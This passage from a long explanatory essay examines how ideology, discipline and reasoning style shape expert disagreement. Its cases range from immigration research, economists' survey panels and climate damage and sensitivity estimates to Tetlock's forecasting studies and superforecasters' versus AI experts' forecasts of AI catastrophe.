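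Borjas and Breznau scored each combination of choices by the average estimate it produced across all teams. The combinations the two sides chose differed by 0.058 on this score, or 68% of the adjusted gap. With a different measure of the teams' views, the figure was 54%. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest scores, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

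Nobody recorded how the teams arrived at their choices. Researchers could produce this pattern without cheating, because they may stop looking once they find a result that makes sense given their views.

The experiment's organisers originally concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences between estimates. Their analysis compared teams while holding their modelling choices fixed. Borjas and Breznau object that if ideology affects estimates through those choices, holding them fixed hides its effect, just as comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide smoking's effect on lifespan.

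Even on their figures, ideology accounts for little of the total disagreement. Teams' views on immigration, together with their discipline, skill, experience and size, explained about 7% of the variance in the estimates, so ideology alone can't explain more than that. Part of the remaining variance is between models run by the same team, which no team characteristic could explain.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute that there is any effect. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, they reproduced the numbers but concluded that the result depends on a coding error in the adjustment for discipline. They found that the error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. The adjustment compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated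 effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include the four teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

They also tried 84 versions of the analysis. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, the effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. The post also questions why an effect barely visible in the raw data should appear once disciplines are held constant. A commenter there doubts that the experiment had a clear pro-immigration answer, since some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for welfare programmes.

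Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. In the original article, they ran 883 versions of their own and found an effect at the 10% significance level in 88% of them. Each side chose which versions to count, so comparing the percentages can't settle the argument. The article also acknowledged that only 9 of the 71 teams were anti-immigration and that the experiment wasn't designed to test for ideology.

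The effect depends on how researchers classify four teams, so it is weak evidence that policy views shift results. The experiment is much better evidence that competent researchers can get opposite answers from the same data, whatever their politics.

### Do leading economists form camps?

Surveys of economists' opinions cover many topics besides growth. Since 2011, the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked a panel of leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Gordon and Dahl's *Views among Economists* (2013) analysed the answers to 80 of these questions and found little sign of separate schools. Only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, and on 32 of the questions none did.

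Gordon and Dahl defined consensus generously, because they didn't count "uncertain" as disagreement. When the panel considered whether new Federal Reserve policies would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012, 54% disagreed and 41% were uncertain, which they counted as a consensus. If "uncertain" counts as a separate answer, 30% of responses overall differed from the most common one.

Panel members agreed more when there was more research on a question. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" answers than questions with none, and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus. This fits the idea that priors matter less when there is more evidence. But the remaining disagreements didn't follow schools in Gordon and Dahl's tests. Economists who worked in the same department, or had taken their doctorates at the same university, were no more likely than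 others to agree. The panel disagreed most about whether fracking for natural gas would boost US exports, and opinion on that did not split along obvious party lines.

Where economists earned their doctorates did predict their confidence. Compared with economists who trained at Berkeley, those from Chicago rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale, and those from MIT about 1.3 points higher.

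Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, analysed the same panel, which by then covered 51 economists and nearly 200 questions, and reached a different conclusion. They distinguished polarisation, in which people form two separate clusters with few in between, from alignment, in which people's opinions on one question tend to go with their opinions on others. Economists who mostly agree about the minimum wage and government stimulus can still be aligned if those slightly more favourable to one are usually more favourable to the other.

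To look for alignment, Van Gunten and colleagues used principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which answers to many questions vary together most. They found a dimension running from support for free markets to support for government intervention. An economist's position on it was related to party ties and to department. Economists who wrote papers with the same colleagues also tended to be closer together. Van Gunten and colleagues suggest that economists choose like-minded co-authors and may then reinforce one another's beliefs, but didn't try to separate the two effects.

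The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Gordon and Dahl measured whether pairs of economists agreed across all the questions, including many on which hardly anyone dissented. Van Gunten and colleagues used principal components analysis, which picks out the questions on which answers vary together and so can detect a pattern that the other questions would hide. They also found no evidence of two opposing camps, but describe the profession as partly structured by ideology.

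Neither analysis shows what share of the disagreement among economists in general is between groups. The panel came from seven top departments, and its organisers chose members who differed in age, expertise and party. Some of the questions also had textbook answers, which makes consensus look stronger than it would if all of them were contested.

Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists’ belief spaces using survey data*, used representative survey data and again found both ideological alignment and moderately high agreement among economists. The survey showed no separate division between Keynesians and their opponents over how to stabilise the economy. On these questions, economists' political leanings predict their opinions better than their side in the old dispute about macroeconomic theory.

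## Do climate estimates cluster by discipline or method?

Natural scientists and economists have both estimated what global warming will cost, so comparing their estimates can help show how far a discipline shapes its members' forecasts. Surveys of economists alone can't show this, because economists share much of their training. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reported interviews with 19 experts, whose answers covered a very wide range, with mainstream economists and natural scientists far apart.

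*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sample of 19 had ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Nordhaus was one of the economists, eight of whom worked mainly outside environmental economics.

Respondents considered three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave a central estimate of the loss in world output, a low estimate (with a 10% chance that the loss would be smaller) and a high one (with a 10% chance that it would be larger). Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, list the answers of the 18 people who gave numbers. For 3°C by 2090, the average losses, in per cent of world output, were:

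| Group | People | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 5.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The natural scientists' average low estimate was higher than the mainstream group's average high estimate. For 6°C of warming by 2090, individual central estimates ranged from 0.8% to 62%.

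The three groups account for 49% of the variance in the central estimates for 3°C, or 33% of the variance in their ranks. With 18 people in three groups, chance alone would produce about 12%. The natural scientists' average rests on two answers, 5% and 21%. One environmental economist answered 16.3%, while the other two answered 1.9% and 1.5%. The groups are too small for the exact size of the gap to mean much.

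Many accounts of the survey give a much larger gap. Nordhaus wrote that the eight economists from other fields saw about one thirtieth as much potential for a calamitous outcome as the natural scientists did. Keen and colleagues treat this as the ratio between the damages the two groups expected. The groups' average damage estimates differ by a factor of about nine, so the factor of 30 probably refers to the chance of a calamity.

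### What the respondents disagreed about

Mainstream economists were confident that societies would adapt to a warmer climate, while natural scientists worried about irreversible changes such as shifting ocean currents. One respondent called the likely effect of 3°C of warming "small potatoes". One natural scientist declined to give numbers and marvelled that economists could estimate economic loss from a single global temperature, which the scientist called "an extremely poor surrogate for a description of the climatic conditions".

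Respondents also disagreed about what counts as a loss. One economist gave no weight to the existence of species, adding "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Another respondent thought losing genetic diversity might substantially reduce incomes in the tropics. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large damages tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which record market activity. Some of the gap in the totals may therefore reflect different ideas of what to include.

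An analyst can exclude a whole discipline by the way they combine such answers. When Nordhaus used the survey to test a model of climate policy, he dropped the three highest and three lowest estimates, and the three highest included those of both natural scientists who had given numbers. Roughgarden and Schneider kept all the estimates. When they put the natural scientists' central estimates into Nordhaus's model, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the cost of warming, the best carbon tax was about six times as high as with his original damage estimate. Schneider had a stake in the matter because he was one of the climate scientists in the survey.

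### Has the gap lasted?

Economists who study climate now give much higher damage estimates than the mainstream group did in 1994. In 2015, the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading economics journals since 1994. These economists expected 3°C of warming to cost about 10% of world output, which is closer to the natural scientists' 13% than to the mainstream group's 1.5%.

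This doesn't show that economists changed their minds. Most of the 1994 economists were not climate specialists, so the better comparison is with the three environmental economists, whose average was 6.6%. People who choose to study climate change may also have been more worried from the start. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) then invited a larger group of 2,169 economists, and 738 (34%) took part. These respondents widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably exceed the costs. But neither survey asked natural scientists, whose estimates may also have risen since 1994, so the gap between them and economists could be as wide as before.

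*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) asked experts how likely they thought various economic outcomes of climate change were, without requiring them to use a particular model. Pindyck used the answers to estimate an average social cost of carbon, which is the damage per ton across many tons of emissions rather than the damage done by one more ton. Trimming the outlying answers lowered the estimate from $200 a ton or more to between $80 and $100, so, as in 1994, a few extreme answers had a large effect on the result.

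### Three ways to price a warmer world

Most published damage estimates come from economists, and these estimates also vary widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, collected 19 estimates for its 2014 report, ranging from a gain of 2.3% of world income at 1°C of warming to a loss of 12.4% at 3.2°C. One of the 19 was the 3.6% average from Nordhaus's survey. The rest came from three main methods, which Keen and colleagues describe.

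The most common method is enumeration, in which economists estimate the harm to each sector, such as farming or forestry, and add up the results. In 1991, Nordhaus judged that about 3% of US output came from sectors highly sensitive to climate, 10% from moderately sensitive ones and 87% from sectors that warming would hardly affect. With those proportions, even if both groups of sensitive sectors lost a tenth of their output, the whole economy would lose only 1.3%. Nordhaus put the loss from 3°C of warming at a quarter of 1%, and suggested raising it to about 1% to allow for unmeasured effects.

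Keen and colleagues object that climate change can harm indoor work too, because factories need power, materials and workers, and can burn or flood. This is a strong objection to treating 87% of the economy as nearly immune, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be. Some of the critics, including Keen, are economists, so the dispute doesn't divide entirely by discipline.

The statistical method uses observed temperatures and incomes. Some studies compare warm places with cool ones and assume that a place that warms will become like those that are already warm. Keen and colleagues fitted such a curve to US states and found that temperature explained only 10% of the variation in output per person. They add that Alaska can be rich partly because it buys grain from Iowa, which would help less if Iowa's harvests failed too.

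Other statistical studies follow the same places from year to year, and their results depend heavily on whether they assume heat lowers the level of output or its growth. If a permanently hotter climate lowers a country's output by 1%, the country is still 1% poorer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. If it lowers annual growth by one percentage point instead, the country is nearly 40% poorer by then. A short run of data may fit both assumptions almost equally well.

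General equilibrium models take estimates of harm to individual sectors and work out how prices, trade and production would adjust. If wheat becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so farmers elsewhere plant more and consumers switch to other foods. The total losses in these models therefore tend to be smaller than the sum of the sector estimates. The models also leave out any harm that the sector estimates omit.

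An estimate depends on which effects researchers include as well as on how they calculate it. The 12.4% loss, the largest of the 19, came from comparing places, as did some of the small losses, but it included only effects outside the market.

When the IPCC returned to the subject in 2022, its *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* gave no single range for global damages because the estimates varied so widely and the methods were too hard to compare. One of its figures sorts the estimates into statistical models, structural models (which represent the workings of the economy explicitly) and meta-analyses (which pool earlier results). According to the IPCC reviewers' criticisms, quoted by the London School of Economics, statistical studies may capture the effects of weather rather than climate, and they extrapolate beyond the conditions in their data. The reviewers also said that the observational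 basis of structural models is uncertain, and that neither approach handles large single events well, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

Averaging the estimates would have given more weight to whichever method had more papers. If ten papers using one method estimate a 2% loss and two papers using another estimate 15%, the average is about 4%. Eight more papers using the second method with the same result would raise the average to 8.5%, even if they relied on the same data.

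Researchers from different disciplines can also draw opposite conclusions from the same paper. In 2008, Lenton and others surveyed climate tipping points and warned that several could reach their threshold this century. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus cited the paper to justify leaving tipping points out of his damage function, writing that it found no critical ones with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached 3°C. Keen and colleagues, who include Lenton, reply that the 300 years in the paper is how long the Greenland ice sheet would take to melt after passing its threshold. That threshold could be as low as 1°C. The dispute is about facts, and the original paper largely settles it in Lenton's favour.

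### Facts, values and the discount rate

Other disputes about climate policy, such as which discount rate to use, would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Most of the damage lies far in the future, so economists use this rate to convert it into present money. A $1 million loss 100 years from now counts as about $138,000 today at a rate of 2% a year, and about $20,000 at 4%.

A common formula for the rate is:

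discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the pure rate of time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight only because they live later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. Events can prove a forecast of g wrong. The choice of δ is mainly an ethical judgement, and the choice of η is at least partly one.

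Suppose two economists agree that η is 1 and growth will be 1.5%, but one sets δ at 0% and the other at 2%. Their discount rates are 1.5% and 3.5%, and data on growth cannot resolve the difference. Another pair could reach the same two rates through a factual disagreement, if they agreed that δ is 0.5% and η is 1 but forecast growth of 1% and 3%.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled*, asking about each component separately to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. In an earlier version of the paper, the recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%. At 10%, the $1 million loss counts as $73 today. Yet more than three quarters of the experts found the median rate of 2% acceptable. Experts who recommend different rates can still accept the same one, so a survey that asks only for their preferred rates makes them look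 further apart than they need to be when choosing a policy.

A value judgement can change the recommended emission cuts more than a large disagreement about damages. Roughgarden and Schneider halved the pure rate of time preference in Nordhaus's model from 3% to 1.5%, keeping the survey's average central damage estimate. This raised the optimal emission cuts more than keeping the 3% rate and switching from the experts' central damage estimates to their high ones. A natural scientist and an economist who want different carbon taxes may therefore agree about the damage but disagree about how much future people should count.

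### How three kinds of evidence gave one range

Climate scientists have long been uncertain about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A 1979 report put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In 2013, the IPCC gave the same range and added that the true value had at least a 66% probability of lying inside it. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the 66% range to between 2.6°C and 3.9°C.

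The 25 authors used three lines of evidence. Process evidence concerns how clouds, water vapour, ice and other parts of the climate respond to warming. Historical evidence is the record of warming as greenhouse gases accumulated. Palaeoclimate evidence comes from the distant past, including the last ice age. Few scientists fully understand more than one or two of these subjects, and earlier estimates had often relied on only one line of evidence.

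They began by choosing one definition. Different researchers had used "climate sensitivity" for slightly different things, so some apparent conflicts between their results were not real. Sherwood and colleagues imagined a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and used the climate's behaviour over the next 150 years to estimate the long-term warming per doubling, which they called S. A simple equation connects S to things scientists can study:

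S = −F/λ

F is the extra energy trapped when carbon dioxide doubles, and λ is the change in the net energy the planet takes in per degree of warming. If F is 4 watts per square metre and λ is −1.3, each degree of warming sends an extra 1.3 watts per square metre back to space, and S is 4/1.3, or about 3.1°C.

For each line of evidence, the study calculated a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if S had a given value. It then multiplied the prior by all the likelihoods and rescaled the results so that the probabilities added up to 1. As an invented example, suppose S can only be 2°C, 3°C or 5°C, and each is equally probable at the start.

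| S | Process | Historical | Palaeoclimate | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 9% |
| 3°C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 84% |
| 5°C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 7% |

The three lines of evidence would separately give 3°C a probability of 50%, 42% and 63%. Together they give it 84%, because a value keeps a high probability only if it fits all three.

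Lines of evidence with different ranges need not conflict. As Sherwood and colleagues point out, if one line shows that climate sensitivity is above 3°C and another that it is between 0°C and 4°C, together they place it between 3°C and 4°C. In their assessment, all three lines were hard to reconcile with a value below 2°C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C came from how much the planet cooled in the last ice age. Historical warming is less useful for ruling out high values, because warming in the twentieth century could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity was high.

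Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent for a given value of S. For instance, learning exactly how much pollution particles cooled the planet in the twentieth century should not change how scientists interpret the ice age. An error shared between lines would make the final range too narrow. This is a real risk because the study used climate models to help interpret all three lines. The study therefore tested the effect of relaxing the independence assumption or leaving out a line.

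The prior still mattered too. The main calculation spread probability evenly over the possible strengths of each feedback, the ways in which warming causes further changes that amplify or reduce it. Because S depends on 1/λ, this does not spread probability evenly over S, just as spreading probability evenly over the side length of a square does not spread it evenly over the area. Another calculation used an even spread over S. Across the tests of priors and other assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C. Stronger evidence would have made the prior matter less, as in the prior-and-signal model of growth forecasts.

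The method still required judgement about how much uncertainty to assign to each line of evidence, which the assessment acknowledges is partly subjective. But a critic who thinks the uncertainty assigned to clouds was too small can change that likelihood and recalculate the range. This makes it possible to locate a disagreement without recruiting people with opposing conclusions, as an adversarial collaboration must.

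Sherwood and colleagues could combine their evidence because all of it bore on one agreed quantity, they stated how probable the evidence was at each value of that quantity, and they had physical data to calculate those probabilities from. Most estimates of economic damage don't meet the first of these conditions. Lost market output and the value of an extinct species are different quantities, so researchers can't use evidence about one to narrow the range for the other.

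## Do forecasts of world politics follow ideology?

Many political forecasts resolve within a few years, so researchers can compare what experts of different ideologies expected with what happened, and ask those who were wrong whether they have changed their minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* describes 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, who had made more than 82,000 predictions by the time the study ended in 2003. The online magazine Cato Unbound gives the number of predictions as about 28,000. A typical question had three possible answers, so the two counts roughly agree if the larger one treats the probability given to each answer as a separate prediction.

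Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. For one question, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. For another, they might be GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

Tetlock scored the experts' calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone who always gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them happens each time, but doesn't discriminate at all. Tetlock used this strategy as a benchmark and called it the "chimp".

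Such scores need many forecasts. Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a general who expects to win a battle and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. It is easier to tell which by looking at all the battles that generals gave a 70% chance of winning.

Tetlock also placed the experts on three scales of belief. The first ran from left to right. The second ran from realists, who see world politics as a contest for power between states, to idealists or institutionalists, who expect international law and organisations to restrain that contest. The third ran from "doomsters" to "boomsters", according to their optimism about growth and human potential. An outsider can place people on the first two scales without seeing their forecasts, but the third is harder to separate from a forecast because optimism about growth is partly a prediction.

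### Left and right on the Soviet Union

Tetlock (2007) recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that in the 1980s, liberals were sure Ronald Reagan was dangerous and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Political advisers on both sides then explained away their wrong predictions about Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse.

Ideology also shaped experts' views of the past. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* summarises a 1999 paper in which Tetlock asked experts how history might have gone differently. Liberals thought that fairly minor events could have made the Soviet Union much better, while conservatives thought the same about South Africa. Nobody can rerun history, so evidence has little chance of resolving the disagreement.

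In the same paper, Tetlock asked experts how they would react if a research team announced new evidence, and chose at random which side the evidence favoured. The experts scrutinised it closely only when it contradicted their views. This can be rational. If your bathroom scales show that you have lost 20 kilograms overnight, it makes sense to suspect the scales. But someone who never checks agreeable evidence will accept bad studies only when they support their views, and become more confident than the evidence warrants.

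Newer evidence on schools of international relations mostly concerns what people recommend. *Challenges to Creative Thinking* presented military officers with crises and recorded how they justified their advice. Most relied on realist ideas, but more than a third appealed to classical liberalism or moral reasoning. The theory an officer expressed correlated with whether they preferred to stand firm or launch a limited strike. This correlation is weak evidence that theory shapes forecasts, because the officers may have chosen justifications to fit their advice, and two officers can recommend different actions while expecting the same consequences.

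### One big idea or many small ones

Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that forecasters' accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with left–right ideology or the realist–idealist scale, and only a weak one with optimism. Moderates on all three scales were somewhat more accurate than extremists. Education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and famous experts did slightly worse. Groups can be equally accurate while making different forecasts, as with Keynesians and monetarists.

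The strongest predictor of accuracy was how the experts reasoned. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock writes that "what experts think matters far less than how they think." He borrowed two labels for styles of reasoning from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions between them.

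Overcoming Bias gives the following scores. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Best statistical models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's recent past | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| "Chimp" | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%. Forecasts from the best statistical models explained 47% on average.

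Collins reports a criticism from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the study makes experts look worse than they are. The questions were hard, and the answer options already excluded absurd outcomes, such as growth of a million per cent, which made random guessing more accurate. Tetlock also tested undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. Caplan's objection to comparing experts with chance is fair, but it does little to explain why foxes beat hedgehogs on the same questions.

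Ideology was a poor guide to accuracy overall, but it mattered among hedgehogs, the forecasters committed to one theory. Hedgehogs with extreme views did far worse than moderate ones, while extremism made little difference among foxes. Hedgehogs also did worse in their own fields than outside them, whereas foxes did better in theirs. Perhaps specialist knowledge gives hedgehogs more material to defend their theory with.

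Yet the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs' more extreme mistakes partly cancelled out, which happens only if the errors point in different directions.

Open-mindedness also had a drawback. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their answers to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Someone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe by listing many routes to it could overestimate the risk in the same way.

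### Promised and actual changes of mind

Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds as much as their own earlier answers required, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether they respond to evidence. Before an event, experts said how confident they were in their view of the forces behind it. They also said how likely each outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence they should have once the outcome is known.

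Suppose Vera, an expert, is 80% confident in 1988 that the Communist Party has a secure hold on the Soviet Union. She gives a 10% chance of a Soviet collapse within five years if she is right, and a 60% chance if her rivals are right. When the Soviet Union collapses in 1991, the odds on her view should fall by a factor of six, from 4:1 to 4:6, and her confidence should drop from 80% to 40%.

Collins reports that when an outcome surprised them, foxes moved their estimates by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. Vera would end at 56% if she responded like the typical fox and at 72% if she responded like the typical hedgehog.

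This is stronger evidence of attachment to a view than a gap between two groups' forecasts. Mira and Joe, the two readers of the AI deception experiment, could reasonably disagree about how much it should count, but Vera chose the weight of the evidence herself, before she knew which view it would support.

Vera's reluctance to update can also widen the gap between schools. Suppose her rival Karl starts with 20% confidence in her view, accepts the same conditional probabilities and updates fully. His confidence falls to 4%. If Vera also updated fully, the gap between them would stay at 12 decibans. If she moves only 19% of the way, the gap grows to 18 decibans, even though they agreed in advance how strongly a collapse would count against her view.

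Hill, in *Learning Together Slowly*, found some of this asymmetry in an experiment on how people learn political facts. Overall, participants changed their beliefs about 73% as much as Bayes' rule required. When the information agreed with their existing beliefs, Hill could not distinguish their updating from perfect use of the rule.

Tetlock's experts also tended to forecast as if their own view were certainly correct. If Vera is 80% confident in her own theory, which gives a Soviet collapse a 10% chance, and 20% confident in a rival theory that gives it a 60% chance, her overall probability should be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. If she ignores the chance that her rivals are right, she will say 10%. When two schools both do this, their forecasts differ by more than their confidence in their theories justifies.

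### "Almost" and "not yet"

Experts who were wrong had several ways to protect their views. Tetlock's first chapter gives examples from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes more general forms:

- It almost happened. The 1991 coup against Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism.
- It hasn't happened yet. Weapons of mass destruction will still turn up in Iraq.
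- It was the right mistake. Overestimating Saddam Hussein's weapons was safer than underestimating them.
- Other things didn't stay equal, so the forecast no longer applied.
- Politics is too unpredictable for the failure to mean much.

These defences seem to have protected experts' confidence in their theories. Across Tetlock's forecasts, experts who said they were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time, according to Bet On It. But experts with more reason to be surprised by the outcomes stayed nearly as confident in their theories as those with less.

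In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), a later chapter, Tetlock accepts that some such defences can be rational. Political disputes often depend on hard-to-refute claims about what would have happened under other policies, and on moral claims, which are impossible to refute.

The details of an event can also change how much it should shift a forecaster's confidence. Suppose Vera learns that the coup came very close to succeeding. She might reasonably judge that a collapse was then only twice as likely on her rivals' view as on her own, instead of six times as likely. Her confidence should then fall to 67% rather than 40%, which makes a hedgehog's 72% look less stubborn.

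Experts who had been wrong often defended their forecasts by saying they were almost right, but experts who had been right rarely admitted they were almost wrong. Real near misses should count against both groups, so this difference suggests that many experts used the defence because it suited them.

Saying that a forecast hasn't come true yet can be reasonable if it predicted a trend without a firm date. Some hedgehogs argued that they understood where the world was heading even if they couldn't predict particular events. But they held many conflicting ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run.

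The "right mistake" defence can justify taking a precaution, but not forecasting a higher probability. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without thinking that the house will probably burn down. Tetlock changed the scoring rules to allow for near misses and right mistakes, but foxes still scored better.

### Whether keeping score makes people more moderate

Forecasting tournaments make these defences harder to use. Forecasters have to give a numerical probability that a defined event will happen by a deadline, rather than say that it "might happen". They can't improve their scores by saying that it just hasn't happened yet.

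In 2019, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported on whether taking part in forecasting tournaments also makes people less polarised. Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) quotes the study's abstract, which gives the example of people claiming that Donald Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory jobs. The hope is that people's views will move closer together if they have to replace such claims with probabilities and then see how accurate they were.

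The study compared forecasters with non-forecasters in a two-year tournament about events in the United States. According to a summary by the forecasting company Good Judgment, people who actively took part had less polarised policy preferences and saw both their own politics and their opponents' as more moderate. The summary gives no effect size.

Harford (2018) says in *Why good forecasters become better people* that the study suggests making forecasts can improve a person's character. This assumes that forecasting made people's views more moderate, but people with moderate views may be more willing to keep forecasting for two years. People can also become more moderate about policy without agreeing more about what will happen.

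### Two years, 25 years and 2100

Almost all this evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Vera's five-year question follows one that Tetlock put to experts on the Soviet Union in 1988. The later intelligence-agency tournament was larger, but its questions covered even shorter periods. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events, all of which resolved within two years.

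*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts, accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

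Tetlock and colleagues then tested how much these results depended on events that could have gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. One rare event could therefore have changed which group looked better, even after 25 years.

A forecast made in 2022 about human extinction by 2100 covers 78 years, more than three times as long. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools should agree in advance how much particular outcomes should change their views, and that someone should then track who keeps to the agreement. For AI risk, those outcomes would have to come long before 2100, and the two sides would first have to agree on what they imply about extinction.

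## How far do estimates of AI catastrophe differ between communities?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about AI risk at the same time and under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The full report counts 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, swaps the two numbers. This must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

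Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate change. The other 15 studied long-run threats to humanity in general. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts were not a random sample of their professions. In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

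### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and after that in teams that mixed the two groups. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's arguments. Each team also summarised the main reasons its members had given for high and low forecasts.

Forecasters who correctly predict extinction cannot be rewarded afterwards, so the organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and explanations that helped other people forecast better. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a probability and also guessed the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters, with closer guesses scoring higher.

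### What the groups predicted

Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median probabilities that AI would cause each were:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
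| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050, and 200 times for 2030. In percentage points, however, the gap was wider for later dates, growing from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

The ratio kept shrinking when the organisers looked beyond 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. Among those who replied, the medians for extinction were:

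| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

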